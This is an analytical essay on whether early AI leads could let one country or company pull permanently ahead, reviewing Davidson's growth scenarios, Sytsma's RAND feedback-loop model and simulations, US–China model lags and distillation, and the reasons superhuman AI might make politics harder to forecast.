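A company could prevent copying more easily than a country could, because it can refuse to sell. Davidson imagines a company that is first to automate AI research and uses its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's skilled thinking, but it would still need factories, machines and robots.

The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital, far more than any company could buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its robots and factories can double their own stock every month, that stock grows to $512 trillion in the nine months, which is more than everyone else has. If the stock doubles once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it grows to only about $1.7 trillion.

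Davidson later decided that his analysis had started too early, because by the time AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, it might be able to design robots that multiply much faster. He still considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would succeed. The government would have strong reason to step in, since a company with that much industry could also build weapons.

### If growth does not accelerate

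Many economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect. According to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux*, Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to raise American output by less than 2% in total over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

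Gains of that size would not let any country outgrow the rest of the world. *AI meets trade*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. If the United States grew faster than everyone else by the full difference of 0.85 points a year, it would need about 130 years to go from a quarter of world output to half. It would still need about 30 years if it alone received the 3.8-point boost that RAND, an American research organisation, attributes to AI agents in its simulations.

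*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews what might hold growth back, including tasks that resist automation, regulation, and customers who prefer things made by people. Even a partial obstacle can limit growth considerably. In a common model of automation, if machines do half of all tasks and the amount of human work stays the same, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 41%, and it would double output only if machines did every task.

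Both sides can cite history. Growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and some Asian economies later grew by more than 10% a year. But Matt Clancy, the sceptic in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, points out that few people think a sudden increase in the supply of intelligence caused those accelerations. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* treats the reports on explosive growth as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

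The low estimates are mostly about AI that does part of people's work. They are good evidence against a country outgrowing the world in the next few years, but they don't cover what would happen if machines did nearly all work, including research and building more machines. Someone could accept Acemoglu's figure for this decade and still think Davidson might be right about a later one.

### Countries that get AI late

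Even if growth isn't superexponential, a country can fall far behind by starting to use AI later than others. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists low wages as one cause of delay. If a robot costs $50,000 a year, using it to replace a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle saves $15,000. Replacing a worker who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, adds $48,000 to costs. Poor countries also pay more to borrow and often lack reliable electricity.

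Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, turns this into a model. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. If machine costs halve every *h* years, and the cost of machines relative to labour is *c* times as high in the poorer country, that country automates each task

*D* = *h* log₂(*c*)

years later. With *h* at three years and *c* at 10, the delay is about ten years. This is a little longer than the gap of six to eight years between early and late countries in the arrival of the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, but poor countries also used new technologies less heavily once they had them.

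In the main scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and poorer countries get the same increase ten years later. Once both groups have received the full increase, the poorer countries' incomes are lower than they would have been without the delay by a factor of *e*^(*BD*), where *B* is the increase in the growth rate (0.16) and *D* is the delay in years (10). That factor is *e*^1.6, or about 5. The same formula gives the other figures here.

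| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Growth reached | Income lost to a 5-year delay | Income lost to a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.8 |
| 75% | 12.1% | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 2.7 |
| 100% | 18% | Factor of 2.2 | Factor of 5.0 |

The 18% comes from another economic simulation, and Latham-Proença warns against relying on the exact result. The model leaves out trade and foreign investment, and assumes that poor countries eventually get the full benefit. In the model, if machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the delay would fall to five years and the loss to a factor of 2.2, so faster progress in AI could leave poor countries less far behind.

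If growth then stays at 18%, the gap stays the same. If the boost fades everywhere, the late countries catch up, and if growth keeps accelerating, as Davidson expects, the gap keeps widening. Late countries could also grow faster than the leaders if growth came mainly from ideas that anyone could copy. The Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent, since Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

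Models that predict much less growth also predict a widening gap between countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, find that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, expect late adopters to suffer at first because capital becomes more expensive. They call the divergence temporary but say it could last a long time. Two in three people already use AI in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many poor ones, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. But the gap between rich and poor countries could widen without one country becoming dominant, because dozens of rich countries could gain together.

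Leicht is more worried about those other rich countries, most of which have no leading AI company. He expects them to keep growing but to matter less and less if they shut out American AI to protect their own firms. He would rather they offered sites and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access, and kept control of things the leaders need, such as ASML's machines and South Korea's memory chips. Their choices also affect Davidson's argument, because a country that keeps out foreign AI slows diffusion just as an American export ban would, and harms itself by doing so.

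## What decides whether an early lead lasts or fades?

In Davidson's argument, a country pulls away because its economy is already large. A country with a modest lead in AI might also pull away if the lead itself helps it get further ahead. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled when this would happen and when rivals would catch up instead.

Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is only a head start, from a decisive economic advantage. A leader has the latter when economic feedback keeps widening the gap and nothing the follower could feasibly do would close it in time. The term describes the gap's direction rather than its size, so a bloc 5% richer than its rival may already have a decisive economic advantage, while a bloc twice as rich may not.

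### How one lead feeds another

The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc of countries. Both have AGI that can replace any human worker. They differ in how good their technology is, how widely they have deployed AI, how much hardware they have for running it, and how much other capital they own, such as buildings and machines.

A lead in one of these can produce a lead in another. Better AI is useful to more businesses, so they deploy more of it. Developers learn from wide use where their systems fail, which helps them build better ones. Extra income pays for more data centres. Meanwhile the follower narrows the gaps by copying the leader's technology, adopting AI in its own businesses and building data centres of its own.

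Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. Zero means that they are equal, 0.1 that the leader is about 11% ahead, and 0.7 that it is about twice as far along. Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap. Once the head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at these rates:

d*x*/d*t* = λx·*x* + β·*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ·*x* + λz·*z*

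Here β measures how strongly wider deployment improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology increases deployment. The terms λx and λz are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink on its own. For example, if λx is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap about every five years.

If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader to improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion, and within the values the report considers, it always makes the gap grow. But the gap can grow even when λx and λz are both negative, through the loop between deployment and learning, provided that

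βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps.

If λx and λz are both −0.2, the gap's slowest rate of change is −0.2 + √(βρ) a year. The gap then shrinks by 1% a year if β and ρ are both 0.19, and grows by 1% a year if they are both 0.21. The table follows a leader that starts about 11% ahead in both technology and deployment. If capital adjusts quickly, that lead makes the leader 1.22 times as rich as the follower.

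| β and ρ | Change in the gap per year | Leader's income after 10 years (follower = 1) | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −10% | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 0.19 | −1% | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 0.21 | +1% | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 0.30 | +10% | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.40 | +20% | 4.4 | About 55,000 |

The last figure is absurd. It arises because β, ρ and the rate of copying stay constant in the equations however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very large size.

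Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI. Sytsma writes that they have no empirical precedent and lets each take any value from 0 to 1.

### When hardware is scarce

A leader that wants to deploy more AI than its chips can run has to wait for more chips. This slows the leader down, so a shortage might seem to help the follower. But if the leader's higher income lets it build data centres faster, the shortage can also keep the follower behind. With λx negative, the gap then grows if

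βμ > λx(λh + μ),

where μ is how strongly a lead in income speeds up the growth of the leader's hardware, and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes on its own.

Sytsma scales μ so that 0.01 corresponds to spending about 1% of output a year on AI infrastructure. If λx and λh are both −0.2, the gap grows only if μ is above about 0.033, or 3.3% of output a year, even when β is at its maximum of 1. If β is instead 0.2, μ has to exceed 0.1, or 10% of output a year. That is the top of Sytsma's range and is something like a wartime mobilisation.

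### Four thousand simulations

Since nobody knows the right parameter values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly, which gives eight combinations with 500 runs each.

In every combination, the two blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower by year 20 in 39% of runs with the shortest head start and slow capital, and in 62% with the longest head start and fast capital. To get that far ahead from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire annual output.

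In the remaining runs the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold, and on average the leader was only about 30% richer after 20 years. So it is true but misleading to say that four out of five simulations diverge. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. Slow capital mostly delayed the divergence.

The hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them (96%), λx was positive, and the gap took about ten years on average to appear. The hardware loop accounted for another 80 runs, which usually took longer, and the loop between deployment and learning accounted for only two. That loop is rare because wider deployment soon uses up the available hardware, and the leader's growth then depends on how fast it can build more.

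#### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Values above zero produce an intelligence explosion, and they make up five-eighths of that range, so the choice of range alone put an explosion in about 62% of runs. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should not accept 39% to 62% as the chance of a hundredfold gap.

The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 runs would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5.5%. For someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance and accepts everything else in the model, the chance of a hundredfold gap is 0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 5.5%, or about 13%.

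The ranges for β and ρ matter in the same way. If λx and λz are both −0.2, the loop between deployment and learning makes the gap grow whenever βρ is above 0.04. About 83% of pairs drawn evenly between 0 and 1 meet that condition, but only about 20% would if the ranges stopped at 0.3. Where these ranges end matters much more than several other choices Sytsma checked, such as a fiftyfold threshold or a smaller share of income for capital, which changed the results very little.

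The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research could make AI software improve about four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. If a tenth remained instead, the limit would be about 0.2. The units also don't match, because the calculation gives the amount by which the leader's technology would pull ahead each year, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when *x* is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.

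### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested what would have happened if the follower had acted when the leader was only five times as rich. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows both its technology and its hardware. Another policy, ecosystem containment, uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows the share of runs in which each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

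| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even when strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, so its exact figures are not very reliable, but the difference between the columns is very large.

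Part of that difference comes from the assumed size of the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can end an intelligence explosion only if λx started below 0.06. A policy that made copying much easier might do better.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is plausible for an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it begins early enough. It is less convincing without an explosion, because strong denial then works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and greater force raises the success rate from 30% to 93% at the fivefold mark.

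In the model, the follower has to restrict the leader's access to chips. A real follower might also lack the means to do this. The United States leads in AI and already restricts China's access to chips.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AGI is reliable and stays under human control. In an appendix, Sytsma lets AI replace human labour only imperfectly. A decisive advantage is then still possible, but a lead in deployment raises income less while people still do much of the work. The model also treats all hardware as one quantity and all output as one good, and leaves out alliances and political reactions. Sytsma offers the results as a guide to the direction and strength of competitive pressures, not as forecasts of income.

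Trade may be the most serious of these omissions. Sytsma's blocs don't buy or sell AI services, but a follower that can rent the leader's AI may become richer without developing its own. The follower might also make something the leader needs, as the Netherlands does with its chip-making machines. Sytsma acknowledges that trade could either widen or narrow the technology gap.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

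The best evidence about λx is how long other companies take to match the leading AI models. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to reach the same scores, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are mostly close to this. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months behind the best closed models, up from three in October 2025. By October 2026 open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

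Estimates disagree about whether the gap with the leading models is shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). For most of 2025, the institute had put the lag at six to ten months, NDTV reports. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes how limits on chips and copying could widen China's lag to as much as nine months.

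A single release can also make the lag seem to vanish. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

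Public releases probably understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this. Rivals also can't train on the answers of a model that nobody outside the company can use. If the leading companies used their best models for research and stopped selling them, diffusion would slow just when AI was starting to speed up research.

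#### Months and capabilities

A fixed delay becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up, as with Davidson's 14-year lead. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a follower that stayed seven months behind throughout would have ended up nearly twice as far behind in points. The technology gap *x* in Sytsma's equations is a gap in capability rather than months.

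Even a steady gap has more than one explanation. Chinese companies may have too few chips to keep up on their own, and may avoid falling further behind only because they keep copying. If so, copying is very fast. A follower that would progress half as fast as the leader without copying would need a λx of about −0.5 ÷ (7/12), or −0.86, to stay seven months behind. The fastest copying in Sytsma's simulations has a λx of −0.30. The simulated speeds may be too slow for AI models, though they may suit technology in the whole economy, which spreads less easily.

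Alternatively, the Chinese companies may be improving as fast as the American ones from a lower starting point. ChinaTalk describes an estimate of this kind by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, and past trends suggest this should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers, cuts that lead by about six and a half months.

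A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling of the American advantage adds only about three months to the lag. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If Chinese companies had to rely on a supply 50 times smaller and could not copy, they would be about 18 months behind by the same rule.

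These explanations lead to different forecasts if copying stops. If copying alone keeps Chinese companies close, they will fall further behind every year without it. If they are improving just as fast on their own, the lag will rise to about 13 months and stay there. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) similarly separates what Chinese companies can do themselves from what they take from American ones.

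Copying a stronger model can greatly improve a weaker one. Training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model raised a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around these defences. If the defences hold, the lag over the next year or two should help to show which explanation is right.

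Ideas also spread without distillation. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But a follower that only copies can't get ahead. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reportedly banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

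All this evidence comes from years when people still did most AI research. It suggests that λx has not been strongly positive so far, but it can't show whether λx will become positive when AI does most of the research, the condition behind 96% of Sytsma's hundredfold gaps.

### Does AI pay for its own chips?

There is less evidence about the other feedbacks. A quarter of American firms use AI and that share is rising slowly, so better models do not seem to have spread it to many more businesses. This suggests a low ρ. But AI companies' revenue is growing rapidly, which implies that existing customers may be using AI much more. The value of β is even less clear. American companies now use more than half their computing power for methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on problems. Much of this practice doesn't need customers, so wide deployment may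 matter less for improving AI than Sytsma's higher values of β imply.

Hardware is scarce now, so the loop through income and chips is more relevant than the one through deployment and learning. Demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027 implies spending of about $760 billion in 2026, or a little over 2% of American output, though not all of it is for AI or in the United States. That share is within Sytsma's range for μ but below the 3.3% in the earlier example.

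The loop also requires income from AI to pay for the hardware. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, about an eighth of what the cloud companies are spending. The comparison is rough, because other companies sell AI too and a data centre lasts for years. Still, most of the money for this spending appears to come from borrowing and from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. America's hardware lead so far comes more from existing wealth and access to chips than from AI income.

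China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they have much less to reinvest. Even with more revenue, they could not get the best chips while export controls keep them out of reach. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this can't make up for its shortage of chips and memory. If China learned to make enough of both, its electricity could become an advantage, and the hardware gap might close much faster than past figures suggest.

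### How much this helps a forecaster

The example with 0.19 and 0.21 shows that a tiny error in β and ρ can reverse the predicted direction of the gap. Over 20 years, however, the error makes little difference, since the leader ends up 18% richer in one case and 28% richer in the other. When the feedback is much stronger, the direction is easier to measure and the gap grows quickly. A useful 20-year forecast therefore doesn't need exact values. If the other values in the example were right, knowing whether β and ρ are closer to 0.1 or 0.4 would be enough to distinguish near-equality from overwhelming dominance.

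Nobody knows even that yet. Sytsma suggests tracking how fast deployment grows, how much each side invests in hardware and how much developers learn from deployment, as well as who has the best model. Those measurements could narrow the ranges before the gap becomes large, but they would have to continue as AI takes over more research, because the values could change.

Governments and companies can also change the values deliberately. Anthropic describes two possible outcomes for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead in AI and one in which China is close behind, and says the result depends on export controls and limits on distillation. Anthropic would benefit from these restrictions because they hold back its competitors, but its basic point that policy can affect the lead is sound.

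## Why would widely available superhuman AI make politics harder to foresee?

Even an economic forecast has to predict some political decisions, such as whether governments will keep their export controls. People who expect politics to become much harder to foresee once superhuman AI is widely available usually give several reasons: change would come faster, governments might stop needing their citizens, many rivals would have superhuman advisers, and the public would react to all of this. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and some could make certain outcomes easier to predict.

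### Ten years of change in one

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. They imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

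As in Hanson's fast-growing economy, a forecast that now holds for ten years might hold for only one. That alone would not make the sequence of events harder to predict. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. A forecaster could still predict as many events ahead, but those events would span fewer years.

Politics would be harder to foresee because people and political procedures would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century's technology arriving on schedule while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Americans held 25 presidential elections between 1925 and 2025, but if the same amount of change took ten years, they would hold two or three. Voters would have far fewer chances to notice that a policy had failed and try another. The American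 drug regulator has to give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and at ten times the speed, that notice would cover as much change as five months does now. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Amodei made a similar complaint in June 2026, saying that AI was moving at a "lightning pace" and policy very slowly.

If a law usually takes three years to pass, a forecaster who says it won't pass next year will usually be right. It is much harder to foresee what officials will do when they decide they can't wait for the usual procedure. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted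 aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. An exercise is weak evidence about a real crisis, but the result is plausible. Such decisions would be hard for an outsider to predict because they may depend on who happens to be present, rather than on a list of required approvals that anyone can look up.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous uncertainty comes before AGI, while governments can't tell what their rivals have. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period, and AGI itself might then improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, so accidents become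 more likely. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being able to see one another's progress, which is difficult while companies keep their best models to themselves.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Political scientists can often predict what a government will do by asking whom it depends on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how states have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and labour. Governments that needed skilled workers built schools, and those that needed willing soldiers had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup.

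AI could remove much of this dependence. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research suggesting that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which would have disrupted industry. If machines did the work, strikes would no longer disrupt industry. AI could also make it easier for governments to suppress protest. Local governments in China have responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and Carvalho cites evidence that the purchases helped suppress protest.

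AI could also reduce government revenue. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment made up about 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain. If AI halved the American revenue from these taxes, the government would lose about a third of its total revenue just as more people needed its help. It would probably turn to the owners of AI for the money, and they would then have more political influence.

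The nearest existing comparison is with states that have large oil revenues, and their politics can't be predicted from those revenues alone. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to argue that governments neglect people whose work they don't need, but its claim that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy that spends heavily on its citizens. Venezuela had elected governments for decades before it became authoritarian and poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily.

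Kulveit and colleagues and Carvalho predict that ordinary people will lose influence once nobody needs them. In some ways that world would be easier to forecast. If soldiers were machines that always obeyed, mutinies would stop and uprisings would rarely succeed, so some governments might last a very long time. But the evidence for any such forecast would be thin, because nearly everything political scientists know about how governments behave comes from governments that needed people, including the oil states, which still need soldiers and officials.

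Forecasters could still ask whom a government depends on, though the answers might be new ones, such as the owners of data centres, the countries that supply chips, or whoever can change the instructions of the machines that do the policing. That would at least show who could bargain with the government.

People can also have influence without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, but politicians in most democracies treat them well because they vote. Parties that compete for office need voters even when the economy doesn't need workers, which is a good reason to doubt that democracies would abandon their citizens quickly. It is less reassuring about the long run, because a government that cancelled an election today would need the cooperation of officials, soldiers and workers who might refuse, and AI could eventually replace them.

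### When every rival has a superhuman planner

When rivals have equally good AI, the result may depend on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Researchers call this the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as how much each side must invest to win, relative to the other.

Suppose AI made it possible to build a weapon that nobody could stop. The table shows the chance of at least one attack in a year, assuming that each group with the weapon decides independently whether to use it.

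| Chance that a given group attacks | 10 groups have the weapon | 10,000 groups have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Almost 100% |

If ten groups have superhuman AI, a forecaster who misjudges the chance that any one of them attacks this year by a factor of ten will still be right that an attack is unlikely. The same mistake can be the difference between an unlikely attack and a nearly certain one if 10,000 groups have it. Wide distribution therefore makes the forecast depend on a tiny probability that nobody knows. The number of groups matters much less if a good defence exists.

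The balance between attack and defence also seems to vary by type of attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think drones may favour attack because a swarm currently costs much less to build than to stop. In computing, the same tool can find a flaw for someone who wants to fix it and for someone who wants to exploit it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI attackers against AI defenders in live contests. When the defenders also had to keep their systems running, the two sides' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

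That is evidence against the view that attackers must win, but both sides in the contests had AI. Large technology companies will presumably buy good defences, but a hospital that takes months to install a security update may still be relying on human defenders against AI attackers.

Nuclear weapons matter most for relations between great powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports fears that AI could let one country attack without fear of retaliation, by finding a rival's submarines and mobile launchers or building a perfect missile defence. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this very unlikely because nobody could test such an attack in real conditions, and the other side could use decoys, move its launchers at random or find other ways to deliver its bombs. This is a strong argument because the attack would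 have to work almost perfectly the first time, and even one surviving missile out of 100 could destroy a city.

Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to make its missiles useless might strike first. Fearon's argument shows that such a fear would probably be mistaken, but a forecaster also has to know whether the leaders will find that argument convincing.

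Interaction between rivals can be analyzed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games and works out what each side would most probably do. When Root adds shared dangers, such as the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, the rivals can have reason to cooperate. The results depend on what the analyst thinks each side wants, which is easier to judge for two governments than for thousands of small groups. Fearon considers small groups the greater danger, because AGI might help them make biological or chemical weapons.

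### The public reacts

A forecast that AI will take most office jobs may lead people to vote for laws that prevent those losses. Leicht compares AI with nuclear power in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*. The scientists who connected the first civilian reactors to the grid in the 1950s probably would not have guessed how small a part nuclear power would play in 2025. Their physics was sound, but they could not have foreseen the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island or how Americans would respond to it.

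Dorrell reports that the economist Tyler Cowen expects "a massive fight" once AI starts to change people's surroundings, but told an audience "I have no prediction about how it is going to go".

Earlier fights over automation give some guidance. Striking American dockworkers won protection against fully automated machinery, but not a total ban on automated equipment. Hollywood writers won limits on AI scripts in 2023 after striking for almost five months. Taxi drivers did much worse, although they resisted in many cities, sometimes violently. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023).

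The main difference between the dockworkers and the taxi drivers was probably leverage. Dockworkers can close a port, but when taxi drivers strike, passengers can use Uber. Office workers whose jobs AI can do would be in the taxi drivers' position if they went on strike. But there are far more of them, so they could have more influence as voters.

A forecast can be accurate even if people respond to it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will eliminate most office jobs if nobody publishes a forecast, and that governments' responses lower this chance by five points for every ten points in a published forecast. Publishing 80% would lower the chance to 40%, but publishing 53% would lower it to about 53%, making the forecast accurate. However, nobody knows how strongly people would respond, and a single accident could change their response overnight.

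Foreign governments would also react. Leicht points to 1914, when Germany's fear of Russia's growing military strength encouraged it to risk war early. A country that expected a rival's AI to leave it permanently behind might take the same risk.

### A careful observer in 1480

The Foundation for American Innovation expects the spread of powerful AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which it links to civil wars and the rise of the nation-state. By 1480, about 25 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible, printers were working in roughly 100 European towns, and a careful observer of the new industry could have predicted quite a lot.

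| Question in 1480 | Could the observer have answered it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will books become cheaper and more common? | Yes, because they already had | Printers had made millions of books by 1500 |
| Will Mainz, Gutenberg's city, lead the trade? | Probably, because Venice was already ahead of it | Venice led for decades |
| Will the Church try to control printing? | Yes, because the pope had authorised censorship in Cologne in 1479 | Rome issued a list of banned books in 1559 |
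| Will heresies spread faster? | Probably | Luther's writings spread through Germany within months |
| Will the western Church split permanently? | No | It split within two generations |
| Which rulers will gain? | No | The kings of England and Sweden, among others, took Church property |

The observer would have known that religious revolts happen. The Church had burned the Czech preacher Jan Hus in 1415, and his followers had then defeated several crusades. The observer could reasonably have predicted another revolt and expected printing to help it. But the Church was also one of the printers' best customers, so it wasn't obvious which side printing would help more.

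The scale of the split depended partly on events that had little to do with printing. Martin Luther, whose protest began the Reformation in 1517, had not been born in 1480. German princes later protected him, while wars with France and the Ottoman Empire distracted the emperor who wanted to stop him. Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, treats the Reformation as an unintended consequence of the press and expects such consequences to dominate the information age too. According to Nextgov's *Our Predictions About the Internet Are Probably Wrong* (2019), even in hindsight nobody thoroughly investigated the press's wider long-term effects until the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein did so in the twentieth century.

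An observer who knew that the Chinese had printed books for centuries without anything like the Reformation would have been less inclined to predict an upheaval at all. The comparison is also selective, because people choose the printing press for its dramatic effects. The telephone changed communication too, but people don't attribute to it anything like the century of religious wars that followed the printing press.

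Superhuman AI differs from the printing press in ways that mostly make AI harder to forecast. A press copied what people wrote, whereas an AI can make plans and carry them out. Printing put some scribes out of work, but European states went on to need more soldiers and taxpayers. People also had time to adjust to printing, since more than 60 years passed between Gutenberg's Bible and Luther's protest, a gap that would be about six years if change came ten times as fast.

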